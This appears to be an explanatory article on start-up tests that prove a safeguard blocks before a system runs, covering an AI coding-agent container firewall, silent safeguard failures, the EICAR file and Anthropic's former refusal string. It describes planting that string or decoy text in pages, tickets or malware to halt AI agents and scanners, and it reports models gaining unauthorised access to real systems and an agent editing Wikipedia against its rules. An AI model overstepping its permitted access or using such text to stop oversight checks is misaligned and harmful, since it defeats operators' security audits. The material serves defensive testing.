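# Start-up self-tests that show a safety control blocks before the system may run

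## What a start-up blocking test is

A start-up blocking test checks that one of a system's safeguards stops an input it is meant to stop, and the system may not operate until it passes. A safeguard here is any part of a system whose job is to stop, refuse or report something harmful, such as the valve control that cuts off gas when a flame goes out or a filter on an AI model's answers. Burner controls, ground-fault breakers and cryptographic modules go through this kind of test, or something close to it, before they are put into operation. Some developers have now built a similar test into the software containers in which AI coding agents run.

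### A firewall that has to refuse a request

Claude Code is a program from the AI company Anthropic in which a language model writes code and runs commands for a developer. It can run inside a development container, an isolated software environment with its own tools, so that the model's commands run there instead of on the developer's own machine. The program normally asks for approval before it acts, but a developer can turn those prompts off to let it work unattended. Anthropic's *Development containers* warns that the model can then reach anything the container's network policy allows, and advises limiting outgoing traffic when the prompts are off. With no one approving commands, security depends heavily on the firewall that enforces those limits.

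Anthropic's example container includes a script that sets up this firewall every time the container starts. The script first clears old rules. While the network is still open, it builds a list of permitted addresses by fetching GitHub's published address ranges and looking up a few other sites, including Anthropic's own service and the main registry of JavaScript packages. It then sets the default to drop all traffic that no rule permits. Finally, it adds a rule that allows outgoing traffic to the listed addresses and another that rejects the rest.

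At that point the script prints a message that the configuration is complete. Many set-up scripts would end there, but this one then sends a request to example.com, which is not on the list, and allows five seconds for a connection. If the site responds, the script prints an error and exits with a failure code. If the request fails, the script counts that as a pass and sends a second request to GitHub, which is on the list. The script exits with an error if GitHub does not respond.

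The request to example.com is a known-bad input, one the tester chose because a working safeguard must block or report it. The request to GitHub is a known-good input, one that a working safeguard must let through.

The test includes a request the firewall should allow because the request to example.com can fail for reasons unrelated to the firewall. The network may be down, or the container may be unable to turn site names into addresses. The script detects only that the request failed. With the first check alone, a container with no firewall and no network would pass, and the agent would have unrestricted internet access as soon as the connection came back.

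Something close to this has happened. In July 2025 Anthropic changed the script to save the name-lookup rules set by Docker, the software that runs the container, before clearing the other rules, and to restore them afterwards. An older copy without this change remained in an add-on, and on some custom networks it left containers unable to look up any site. Such a container cannot reach example.com, with or without a firewall. The old copy did stop with an error, but only because it needed GitHub's address ranges and could not fetch them. The final request to GitHub can detect when the new rules themselves have cut the connection, which the earlier fetch cannot.

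| example.com | GitHub | Likely state | What the script does |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers | not tried | forbidden traffic gets through | exits with an error |
| no answer | no answer | dead network, or rules that block everything | exits with an error |
| no answer | answers | the network works and the firewall blocks | finishes normally |

Even the result in the last row does not prove that the firewall is working. The server behind example.com could be out of service during those few seconds while GitHub is up, and both checks would then pass without a firewall. The firewall also allows outgoing SSH connections (a common way to log in to remote machines) by design, as the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Development containers* acknowledges, so data can leave by that route even when both checks pass. The test gives evidence that the firewall enforces its rules, but not that the rules are the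 right ones.

### Holding back the start

A start gate keeps the agent from running until the test has passed. Without one, the agent may start even after the test reports an error. It is not clear that the Claude Code container has a start gate. Its configuration file lists the firewall script as the command to run after each start and sets the developer's editor to wait for it. Development Containers' *Development Container Specification*, the published rules for such containers, defines waiting to mean that execution should block until the command has executed. It does not specify what an editor must do if the command fails. One editor might refuse to connect, while another might show a warning and open the container anyway.

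cspace-cli, a small tool with the same pair of checks, is more definite. Its *Firewall & Security* calls them the "blocked test" and the "allowed test" and states that the container will not start successfully if either fails. Anthropic describes its own container as a working example, not a maintained base image. Anthropic's container illustrates the method well but is poor evidence of how companies protect their agents in practice.

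Some start gates, such as those in burner controls, go further and put the system into lockout, where it stays off until someone deliberately resets it. A container that fails its firewall check does not lock out, so the developer can try starting it again.

A start gate deals with a failed test. A related design choice is what happens when the safeguard itself breaks. A safeguard fails closed if its breakdown stops the action it guards, and fails open if its breakdown lets the action go ahead. Claude Code offers both behaviours in another of its safeguards, a sandbox that limits which files and sites the model's shell commands can reach. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a software package is missing, the program fails open by default and runs the commands without it, as Anthropic documents. A setting makes the program fail closed by exiting instead.

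A system that fails closed still needs a blocking test. A program can exit when it finds that its sandbox is missing, but it won't exit if the sandbox starts normally with a configuration that is far too permissive. Anthropic's documentation also describes a manual check for this problem, in which the user asks the model to run a few commands, including one that tries to create a file in the user's home directory. Under the default settings, that attempt should fail. This is a canary test, in which someone sends a known-bad input to see whether an installed safeguard reacts. A canary test can take place at any time. It becomes a start-up blocking test when it takes place before operation and the system may not run unless the test passes.

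### Why a quiet day is no evidence

Faults in most equipment become obvious in use. If a pump stops, the water stops, and somebody notices. A safeguard acts only when something bad arrives, so until then a broken one looks the same as a working one. For example, a firewall with no rules lets through all ordinary traffic, just as a good firewall does.

Maintenance engineers have long divided failures into evident and hidden ones. Under a US Department of Energy standard, DOE (1993), a failure is evident if the operating crew would notice it during their normal duties. It is hidden if it comes to light only when someone tries to use rarely used equipment or when a protective system fails to work on demand. Efficient Plant's *Failure Finding* argues that hidden failures affect only protective devices, and it recommends a check done solely to find out whether the device has already failed.

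Suppose that a safeguard raises no false alarms and that no attack comes today. The probability of a day without alarms is then 1 whether the safeguard works or is broken, so a quiet day gives no evidence about which is true, and neither does a year of them. A known-bad input can distinguish the two cases. If the request to example.com would otherwise succeed, a working firewall will almost surely block it and a missing firewall will almost surely let it through. The request to GitHub supports the assumption that the example.com request would otherwise succeed.

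HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, points out that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure increases over time. The probability that the system will not work when a plant needs it also increases, until someone finds the fault and repairs it.

A silent failure is a fault that stops a safeguard from working and gives no sign until the safeguard is needed. In AI systems, failures that set off no alarm appear to be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a study of measurement failures, classed 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and the problem surfaced through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. These were incidents with documented harm, and many did not involve a safeguard in the sense used here, so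 the percentage does not estimate how often safeguards fail. It also leaves out failures that nobody has discovered yet. Wu (2026) describes a closer parallel in *When Errors Become Narratives*, in which 67 checks on an AI agent system turned out to have been running empty strings for months.

Process plants use periodic proof tests to reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Testing and Maintenance*, course material on safety systems that lie dormant in normal operation, Lundteigen and Rausand define a proof test as a planned test designed to reveal every dangerous undetected fault. They add that this is often unrealistic. Setting a fire on an offshore platform to test the fire detectors would be dangerous, so the crew tests them another way and some faults stay hidden. Test coverage is the share of dangerous hidden failures that a given test can reveal. If a detector can fail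 unnoticed in ten equally likely ways and the test would reveal seven of them, the coverage is 70%. The coverage of a start-up blocking test is also usually well below 100%. Unlike an ordinary proof test, a start-up blocking test runs when the system starts rather than on a schedule, and the start depends on the result.

### Checks that answer other questions

Operators often have several kinds of check in place already, and may take one of them for a blocking test.

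The most common check is the heartbeat, which tests whether a process is running. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, a failed liveness probe is one of the events that lead to a container being terminated, according to Kubernetes' *Container Lifecycle Hooks*. A heartbeat helps detect crashes, but a filter with an empty list of rules will still reply to every probe while it lets everything through.

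An integrity check tests whether a file has been altered, typically by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with a stored one. Attestation gives a remote party similar assurance through a signed statement from hardware about which program it is running. Either can succeed when the program is genuine but its settings are wrong or traffic bypasses it. US federal security rules treat verifying functions and checking integrity as separate controls, which the U.S. Department of Education's *System and Information Integrity Standards* (2025) lists side by side.

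For AI safeguards, another candidate is the capability evaluation, which measures how well a safeguard performs on a benchmark. Two kinds of safeguard matter here. A refusal filter is a classifier or rule that stops an AI model from receiving or answering a harmful request. An AI monitor is a program, often a model, that reads an AI system's actions or outputs and flags or stops harmful ones. Developers commonly call both guardrails, and *guardscope* (2026) describes a range of them, from dedicated models that screen text to agents that check another agent's actions against safety rules.

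*OSGuard* (2026) shows how such an evaluation works. Its guardrail model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and an agent's proposed action, then labels the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The evaluators compare these labels with the correct ones. They can use results like these to calculate a catch rate, the share of bad inputs of a stated kind that a safeguard stops or reports.

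A monitor's catch rate describes the monitor as it ran in the experiment. Suppose a monitor catches 95 of every 100 unsafe actions on a benchmark, but a company installs it without the line of code that sends it the agent's actions. In that installation, it catches none. A blocking test would expose the omission with a single blatantly unsafe action, but would show almost nothing about whether the monitor would catch 95 or 60 of every 100 once someone repaired the connection. An operator therefore needs both the benchmark and the blocking test.

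A start-up blocking test should use an input so plainly forbidden that any working safeguard would stop it. If the safeguard misses that input, something has almost certainly broken, and the system should not start. Red-teaming serves a different purpose. A red team tests whether a skilled attacker can beat the safeguard, so it looks for the inputs on which the safeguard is weakest, and there is usually something to find. Guardrails that screen what goes into an AI agent often let some malicious inputs through, and attackers can use those misses to get past them, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). A hard input would therefore make a poor start-up test, because a safeguard that misses it may be working as well as it ever did.

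### Four families of test

Several trades test whether their safeguards work, and these tests fall roughly into four families. Interlock proof tests check that a device that holds a machine back, such as the control on a burner's fuel supply, can do so before it releases the machine. In built-in self-tests, equipment tests its own protective parts. For example, a ground-fault breaker simulates a small leakage current to check that it can detect one. Canary tests send a known-bad input to an installed safeguard from outside. The best-known example is a harmless file that antivirus makers have agreed to treat as a virus. Injected attacks place a realistic imitation of an attack in live work to find out whether a monitor, or the people who read its alarms, will notice it.

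The request to example.com is a canary test that runs when a container starts. Software engineers also use "canary" for two other things. A canary release is a new version of a program that goes to a small share of users first, so that any faults affect few people. A canary can also be a planted secret, such as a fake password that no honest person has reason to use, so that any attempt to log in with it reveals an intruder.

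## Listing the failures the test must reveal

The first step in designing a start-up blocking test is to list the ways the safeguard could be installed and still not block. This list determines what the tester has to send and what to check afterwards. Without it, a tester may check only that the safeguard is present.

One way to write the list is to trace a forbidden action from attempt to refusal and ask what could fail unnoticed at each step. For example, *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* (2026), a programmer's account of a failure on their own machine, describes a scanner that searches new code for passwords and confidential names before the developer commits it (records it in the project's history). Git, the program that keeps the history, starts a short wrapper script. The wrapper calls a Python program, which loads the forbidden patterns and compares the new code with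 them. The wrapper then returns a verdict to Git, which abandons the commit if the verdict is bad.

A safeguard can fail at each of these steps. Someone may never have switched it on, or may not have connected it to the actions it should check. The system may load the wrong version of the safeguard or the wrong policy. The safeguard may be set to log violations without stopping them, or be stuck on "allow". The system may treat an error inside the safeguard as approval. The safeguard may also produce the right verdict, but the rest of the system may fail to act on it.

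### Failures before the safeguard decides

Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with this protection in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers checked none of the exchanges on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web reported this in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, drawing on a risk report the company published in August 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no record to review.

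Anthropic later had a model search every message people sent during those months. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap seems to have done little harm, but it lasted eleven months. Sending one plainly forbidden request from a contractor's account would probably have revealed it on the first day.

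A safeguard can also be running but never receive the actions it should check. Git ignores a script like the commit scanner's wrapper if the file lacks execute permission, so a scanner that works correctly can still never check a commit.

Sometimes the gap affects only some routes. In early 2026 Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot Chat drew on emails labelled confidential, despite a policy that should have prevented it. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reported that the fault affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reported that inboxes were unaffected. Microsoft gave the cause only as a "code issue", so it is unclear whether the policy check ran on those folders and failed or never ran.

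The Office365ITPros article describes a fault that its writer had missed in his own organisation until a reader commented on it. He then sent a message labelled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content, because Microsoft's fix had already arrived. The same test a few weeks earlier would probably have revealed the fault, because the message was in Sent Items. A test that used a labelled message in the inbox would have passed even with the fault present.

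Even a safeguard that receives everything may be enforcing the wrong rules. In the AI agent system that Wu studied, one component looked for a registry file in three places, but the installed system kept the file somewhere else, so the component fell back to an unfiltered mode for five days. It logged this, but nobody read the entry. Its unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) passed throughout because the test files followed the same mistaken layout.

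A wrong network configuration had more serious results in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes three incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. It attributes them to a misconfiguration in another company's test environment. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but it was connected. Anthropic did not discover a fourth incident, from January, until August, and had to scan roughly 481 million transcripts to find all four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. A request to an outside site before each evaluation, like the one Anthropic's container script sends to example.com, would have taken almost no effort and could have revealed the open connection.

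Log-only settings are usually deliberate at first. Many firewalls and filters have a mode that records violations without stopping them, so that administrators can try out new rules before enforcing them. If nobody changes the setting, the safeguard keeps logging violations correctly but lets them through. A tester who looks for the canary only in the log would pass a safeguard in this state. An alarm can have the same fault. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a program meant to keep the message gateway running logged a warning but alerted no one.

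### A checker stuck on "allow"

In February 2014 Apple fixed a bug in the software that iPhones and Macs used to check whether a secure website was genuine. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6* attributes the bug to missing validation steps. It had first reached customers in September 2012, according to *Goto Fail, Heartbleed, and Unit Testing Culture* (Bland, 2014).

A secure website sends the visitor's device a certificate. Anyone can copy the certificate, so the site must also prove that it holds the matching secret key. In the kinds of connection the bug affected, the site does this by signing a temporary key, and the device must check the signature. If the device skips the check, an attacker who controls the network can present a bank's real certificate, sign with a different key, and read or change what passes between the customer and the bank.

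*Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014), a post that the security engineer Adam Langley published on his blog ImperialViolet the day after the first fix, explains the code. Apple's function prepared the data in several steps and then verified the signature. If a step failed, the instruction "goto fail" made the program jump to the end of the function. In one place that line appeared twice in a row, and the second copy had no condition attached, so the program always jumped to the end at that point. When the previous step had succeeded, the stored result was still "no error", and the function returned it without verifying the signature.

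The function therefore accepted invalid signatures as well as valid ones. Connections that used TLS 1.2, a newer version of the protocol, went through a different function that still worked, but an attacker could choose an older version if the device allowed it. Ordinary browsing didn't reveal the bug because ordinary sites sign correctly. A test from the outside could detect it only by presenting a bad signature.

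Langley set up a site that presented his genuine certificates but signed with a completely different key, so any device that loaded the page had the goto fail bug. His normal site, at the same address on another port, signed correctly and served as the known-good input. Wheeler (2014), in *The Apple goto fail vulnerability*, concludes more generally that tests which show only that good inputs produce good outputs are "mostly useless for security".

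It is less clear how hard such a test would have been for Apple to write. Langley thought it would be difficult because the signature check happens deep in the exchange of messages that opens a connection, and the tester needs separate software that can produce a faulty exchange. Bland thought it was easy and wrote one. He moved the preparatory steps into their own function and tested it with one case that should succeed and five that should fail, one for each step. The test fails if there is a second "goto fail" anywhere before the last step.

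Bland acknowledges that he wrote his test with hindsight. It checks one piece of code on a developer's machine and could have stopped the bug from shipping. Langley's site took more work, but it could show whether a particular phone was rejecting bad signatures, which is what a start-up blocking test needs to establish.

A compiler warning might also have caught the bug, since the second jump left code that could never run. But Wheeler found that this check could also fail silently. The widely used compiler gcc still accepted the option to warn about such code years after its developers had removed the feature, and it didn't tell users that the option no longer had any effect. A developer who turned it on could have taken the lack of warnings as a sign that the code had passed the check.

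### Errors that count as approval, and verdicts that nobody obeys

The commit scanner broke when a session ran its Python program without an extra package it needed. The author's machine had three copies of Python, and the one in everyday use had the package, but the session picked a copy that didn't. The program stopped with an error and produced no patterns. The wrapper treated the empty output as an empty list of patterns, so it searched for nothing and reported success. An error message appeared on the screen, but nobody saw it in time.

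After the repair, the wrapper required the Python program to finish without an error, to end its output with a completion marker, and to supply at least one pattern. But if someone wrote an invalid pattern in the list of permitted exceptions, the program that removed permitted matches failed and printed nothing, and the wrapper treated the empty output as proof that no matches remained. In both cases it could not distinguish a search that found nothing from one that failed. AI tools can have the same fault. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) reports that the optional policy enforcer in Google's coding agent Gemini CLI returns "allow" when its model's reply is empty or unreadable.

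A known-bad input reveals this fault only if the error is present when the tester sends it. In an everyday session, the scanner would have caught a planted password and passed the test. The tester therefore has to cause the error deliberately. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* recommends making a required package or policy file unavailable in an isolated environment, then confirming that the system refuses the guarded action and reports which part failed.

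The last failure the test must reveal is a verdict that doesn't stop the action. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, examined AI agents in which an auditor raises a flag when it finds an action unsafe. The controller, the code that carries out the agent's actions, received the flag and carried out the action anyway. Wang changed only the controller, so that a flag stopped the action. Attacks then succeeded much less often, and almost never with models whose flags the program could read cleanly. A benchmark of the auditor's verdicts alone could not have revealed the fault, because the fault was in the controller, so a tester has to check what the agent did.

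### Twenty-two silent failures in one AI agent system

Wu's study shows how such failures arise in a personal assistant that its owner tests heavily. The assistant connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and runs about 40 scheduled jobs on a single Mac. Wu operates it with help from Anthropic's Claude model. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something failed for a time while the automatic indicators stayed green.

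By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which automatically compare the code and the installed system with written rules. Nearly all of them kept passing through most of the incidents. A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the failures, for instance by noticing that a daily digest looked shallow or that an expected analysis had not arrived. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week to read the output, and continued to find more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

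The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest-hidden failure was in a backup to an external drive, which failed because macOS denied the scheduled program access to the disk. macOS also blocked the tools that Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty output, which the diagnostic program recorded as normal. In another incident, a new daily job was complete, tested and registered, but never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler. Three small bugs helped hide the omission, including one in a helper program that did not check whether its own installation command had succeeded.

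Some of the governance checks were themselves faulty and passed for months without testing anything. Each check was a piece of code stored in a configuration file, and the program that ran the checks read that code from a field with a particular name. In 67 checks, about 8% of the final total, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty piece of code, which produced no error, and recorded a pass.

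Wu discovered the problem through what the study calls sabotage validation. Before relying on a new check, someone deliberately introduces the violation it should catch, watches the check fail, and then undoes the violation. For one new rule, the check still passed with the violation in place, and the cause affected all 67. The same practice exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text.

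A start-up blocking test needs to be checked with a deliberate fault before anyone relies on it. For the coding agent's container, a developer could leave out the firewall rules once, in a safe environment, and confirm that the script exits with an error. If the script finishes normally, its earlier passes are not evidence that the firewall works. *When a Commit Guard Cannot Run, It Must Block* applies this idea to a practice scanner with 42 fixed test cases. The paper introduces seven deliberate faults one after another, and each must make the scanner give a wrong answer that the tests detect.

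Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see how much the governance checks had helped. The checks already in place could not have fully caught any of them, and could have given partial warning of two. Twelve involved a kind of problem that no check had covered. In 13 of the 15 cases (87%), the guards Wu added afterwards earned at least half marks for blocking later failures of the same kind.

A list of failures for a start-up test is also likely to be better at preventing repeats than at predicting something new, because people write it largely from failures they already know about. The list should therefore grow with each new incident. Wu also tried to look ahead by staging 16 acts of sabotage, ten based on past incidents and six aimed at suspected blind spots. The system caught all 16 only after Wu added guards for those it missed at first.

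The percentages come from one system over eight weeks, and Wu warns against applying them to other systems. Wu and Claude classified the failures without an independent reviewer, though the incident records are public. The sample contains only failures that somebody eventually found, and it leaves out those that unit tests caught early, which makes the tests look weaker than they are. The 70% may partly reflect an unusually attentive owner. Many of the incidents also concerned ordinary functions, such as digests and backups, rather than safeguards. Regardless of the percentages, the single case of the 67 empty checks shows that a check can pass for months without checking anything.

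### Matching each failure to a test

One known-bad input can reveal most of the failures on the list if it arrives the way a real one would and the tester checks whether the forbidden action happened. A log entry is not enough, because a safeguard in log-only mode also writes one. A "block" verdict is not enough either, because the system may ignore it.

A blatantly forbidden input is not enough to test for two of the failures. An outdated policy will often forbid the same input as the current one, so the tester needs an input that only the current policy forbids. To find out whether the safeguard treats errors as approval, the tester has to cause an error, which is too disruptive to do at every start. Developers can run that test in an isolated copy whenever they change the safeguard or something it depends on.

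| Failure | Cheapest test that would reveal it | Result that gives the failure away |
|---|---|---|
| Never switched on | Send one known-bad input to each installation | The forbidden action happens |
| Not connected | Send a known-bad input by each route that real requests take | The action happens on at least one route |
| Wrong version or policy loaded | Send an input that only the current policy forbids | The action happens |
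| Set to log only | Send a known-bad input and check the outcome as well as the log | The log records a violation, but the action happens |
| Stuck on "allow" | Send a valid input and a copy that is wrong only in the feature the safeguard checks | The safeguard accepts both |
| Error treated as approval | In an isolated copy, remove a file or package that the safeguard needs, then attempt a guarded action | The action goes ahead |
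| Verdict produced but ignored | Send a known-bad input and compare the verdict with what the system does | The verdict is "block", but the action happens |

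## Choosing the known-bad input

Once the tester has a list of failures, they choose what to send from four main options. A reserved marker is a harmless file or piece of text that the makers of a safeguard have agreed to treat as forbidden. A real hazard is the thing the safeguard exists to stop, sent where it can do no damage if it gets through. A simulated hazard imitates the look or behaviour of a real one. A fresh variant is a new example that the tester generates for each test, so that nobody can prepare the safeguard for it in advance.

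Antivirus researchers have argued about these options since the 1990s, and developers of AI filters have since run into some of the same problems.

### The EICAR test file

People who install antivirus software often want to see it catch something, and some have asked researchers for live viruses to try. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, the test file page of the European antivirus institute EICAR, compares testing with a live virus to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. Most vendors used to supply their own harmless test files, but each product did not detect its rivals' files. In the early 1990s a group of researchers created a single test file for all products. EICAR published it, and nearly all the main vendors chose to detect it.

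The file consists of 68 characters that anyone can type into a text editor. According to *Test Files and Product Evaluation* (Harley, Myers and Willems, 2010), the file's creators wanted a helpdesk worker to be able to read it to a customer by phone. The file is also a working program for DOS, an early operating system for personal computers. If nothing stops the program, it prints a message identifying it as the test file. It contains no virus code and cannot copy itself, so a scanner flags it only because the scanner's makers added a rule for it.

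AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), guidance from a body that sets standards for testing security software, summarizes the rule for the test file, which must start with the 68-character test string, be no longer than 128 bytes, and contain nothing else except blank space. A program that detected only this file would pass the test and miss every real virus. Harley and colleagues write that they would not be surprised if some fake antivirus products detected the file.

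Detection therefore shows that the scanner is running and has examined this file. AMTSO calls such a scanner "awake", and its guidance adds that detection does not prove that the scanner is properly configured or can detect any real virus. The rule for the test file does not exercise the scanner's ability to recognise new malware. A scanner has no stored copy of a new virus, so it has to assess the program by what it does or how closely it resembles older ones.

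A scanner may respond differently to the test file than to a real virus. Many products show a special message for the test file, because most researchers think it is wrong to call a harmless file malicious.

A miss can also mislead, because vendors are free to ignore the EICAR test file. MakeUseOf's *What Is the EICAR Test File* reports that Malwarebytes, a well-regarded product, does not always flag it. The company argued in 2016 that detecting the file proves nothing about how well a product works against real threats. A tester should confirm that a healthy copy of the same product flags the file before treating a miss as a failure.

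The EICAR test file is still useful for finding out what a scanner checks. EICAR also offers it inside a zip archive, and inside a zip within another archive, so a user can see how many layers of archive the scanner checks. AMTSO has a web page that imitates an attack by trying to download the file as soon as a browser opens the page. If the download succeeds, the scanner is badly configured or does not follow industry practice.

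The original definition of the EICAR test file covered any file that started with the 68 characters, whatever came after them. A worm writer put the characters at the start of the code for Bat/Bwg.a@MM, and many scanners reported the worm as the harmless test file. EICAR tightened the definition in 2003 to exclude files with anything but blank space after the characters. Likewise, a safeguard should match any marker exactly and should never treat the rest of an input as harmless because the marker is present.

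### Anthropic's refusal string

Anthropic reserved a similar marker for its Claude models. From Claude 4 onwards, classifiers can cut off an answer while the model is still producing it. The developer's program then receives the partial text and the stop reason "refusal". At first, it received no message to show the user. The program has to check for this stop reason, explain the interruption, and remove the refused exchange from the conversation, because the refusals continue if the exchange stays in place.

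Developers needed a way to trigger a refusal for testing without writing a dangerous request. In September 2025, Anthropic's documentation offered a long fixed string that would do this when sent as a prompt.

The string also worked when Claude read it in material from someone else. The blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of AI-generated spam, added it to all the pages of a website so that Claude would end any conversation in which it read one of them. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only inside the HTML tags that mark text as computer code, not in ordinary paragraphs.

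Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, lists other places where an attacker could plant the string, including support tickets, wiki pages, log files and shared chats. One copy could cause refusals for a long time because many programs resend the stored conversation with each new request. Olejnik describes a more serious use in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*. If a company uses a model to audit documents or source code, whoever wrote them can hide the string inside. The audit then ends before any check runs, and its record can look like that of a normal, completed audit.

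In March 2026 an editor on Wikipedia used the string against TomWikiAssist, an AI agent built on Claude that had been writing articles there against the site's rules. The agent fell silent, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. According to *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post the agent wrote for its own blog, the string was on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and each time a scheduled program fetched that page, the session stopped without an error message. The logs recorded violations of Anthropic's usage policy, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task did not help, apparently because the string was already in the saved history of earlier runs.

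Finding the cause took twelve hours. The agent's operator then changed the code to replace the string before the model could read it, and cleared the history. When another editor tried the string about a week later, it had no effect. Gizmodo reported only that the kill switch did not work, although it had worked on the first attempt.

By 13 May 2026, the string had disappeared from Anthropic's documentation page *Streaming refusals*. Frichette noted the same month that Anthropic had changed its system so that the string no longer triggered a refusal. The November 2026 version of the page, *Handle streaming refusals*, explains how to respond to a refusal but offers no new string. A developer who wants to see a real refusal now has to send something the classifiers flag.

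While the string worked, developers could use it to check that Anthropic's service could send a stop signal and that their own program handled it. This did not test whether the classifiers would recognise a request for help with a weapon.

As the Wikipedia case shows, anyone who can get text in front of the safeguard can use a public marker to stop the service. A commenter in *Blocking Claude*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, suggested that Anthropic could honour the string only in the developer's prompt and ignore it in material that a tool had fetched. An operator who runs their own filter can use a private random marker, accept it only from a test account, and replace it regularly.

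It is also risky to depend on a marker that another company controls. If an operator had built a start gate on Anthropic's string, a healthy system would have started failing its test when the string stopped working. The test would also have failed if the operator had protected the agent by removing the string from everything it read, without exempting the test input.

Withdrawing the string did not end the tactic. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) described a malicious software package that opened with text about classified weapons documents, meant to make AI scanners refuse the file before they reached the harmful code. When Cohen gave the file to several models, Claude's safety layer blocked the analysis in every set-up, and Gemini's blocked it when a program sent the file but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read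 to the end and identified the malware. The security company ESET found a similar decoy, a request for help building a nuclear weapon, in a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine.

Ordinary text that a model would refuse can therefore stop a service too, although Olejnik considers it less predictable than a reserved string. An operator who relies on a model to check files should follow Cohen's advice and not count a refusal as a pass. A refused file still needs another kind of check.

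### Real, simulated and fresh hazards

To find out whether a safeguard recognises what it is meant to stop, the tester has to send an input closer to a real threat. EICAR expects antivirus vendors to test against real viruses in an isolated laboratory before every release. A test of a refusal filter is usually easier to contain. The request is only text, and if the filter misses it, the danger is in the model's answer, which the tester can cut short and delete.

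Tests with simulated viruses are hard to interpret, although simulation seems to offer realism without the danger. For many years Doren Rosenthal sold a program that produced simulated viruses. Harley and colleagues object that it rested on the false premise that a product able to detect a real virus should also detect an imitation. Scanners differ in the features they use to recognise a virus, so one that does not flag a harmless fragment may still detect the real virus. Some reviewers nevertheless used the simulator to compare products, and vendors had to add detection for its files to avoid losing marks.

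Spycar, a later set of harmless tools, imitated what spyware does to a Windows computer. Its creators compared the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector and their own tools to a safe imitation of a fire. Harley and colleagues accept that such tools could in principle help evaluate products. By 2010, however, vendors had written detections for Spycar itself, so it was of limited use and little more than another marker.

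The same could happen to a real request if a tester sends it unchanged for long enough. Somebody may add it to the filter's rules or training examples, and the filter will then block it without being able to recognise similar requests. Using new variants avoids this and also prevents a stored result from being used in place of a live one. Aphyr found that Claude often read a saved copy of a web page when it appeared to be downloading it, and had to create new addresses to get a true result.

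A variant has to keep whatever makes the input forbidden. Testers have altered the EICAR file to learn how scanners work, but AMTSO points out that an altered copy is no longer the test file. The copy is also harmless, so there is no reason for a scanner to flag it. Testers can vary a real request more freely, for example by changing the wording around the forbidden part.

Nobody has tried a fresh variant before, so if the safeguard misses it, the safeguard may be broken or the variant may be harder to catch than the tester intended. For a start-up test, the tester should keep the forbidden part obvious, change only incidental details, and first try each variant on a copy of the safeguard that is known to work.

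For most refusal filters, a sensible choice is a private marker together with a few real requests. The marker shows clearly whether the filter is connected correctly, and the requests test whether it recognises obvious cases.

### A known-good partner for every known-bad input

A safeguard that blocks everything passes any test that uses only bad inputs. A crashed filter can pass too, if the system treats its errors as refusals. The container firewall script requests GitHub as well as example.com for a similar reason.

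Excessive blocking is a problem with AI filters. Anthropic admitted that the version of its classifiers used in early tests had "impractically high refusal rates", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system*. A later version was much better but still made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries, according to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this refusal rate and the extra computation limited the system's practical use.

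A single harmless question would miss a problem of that size more than 99 times out of 100. A known-good input paired with the known-bad one can show that a filter is blocking everything, or everything of a certain kind, but measuring a small excess of blocking requires a proper evaluation.

The partner should differ from the known-bad input as little as possible. Suppose a tester sends a long, technical request for a weapon recipe, and then the word "hello" as its partner. If the filter blocks only the request, it may have reacted to the request's length or to any chemical term in it. Formatting can also matter, as Aphyr's tests with the refusal string showed, so if the known-bad input is inside code tags, its partner should be too.

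The best partner for a marker is usually the same string with one character changed, sent in the same way. Some scanners have labelled altered copies of the EICAR file as modified test files, so the tester should first check how a working safeguard treats the partner.

Choosing a pair of real questions, one allowed and one blocked, takes more thought. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives a good example, with rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The two requests can be worded almost identically, but the filter should clearly stop only the second.

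A harmless question makes a poor partner for the forbidden one if it is close in meaning as well as in wording, because a working filter may sometimes block it and the self-test would then stop a healthy system from starting. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that beneficial work in the life sciences can trigger the classifier for biological harm, and that harmless security work can trigger the one for cyberattacks.

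### An example: a filter on chemistry questions

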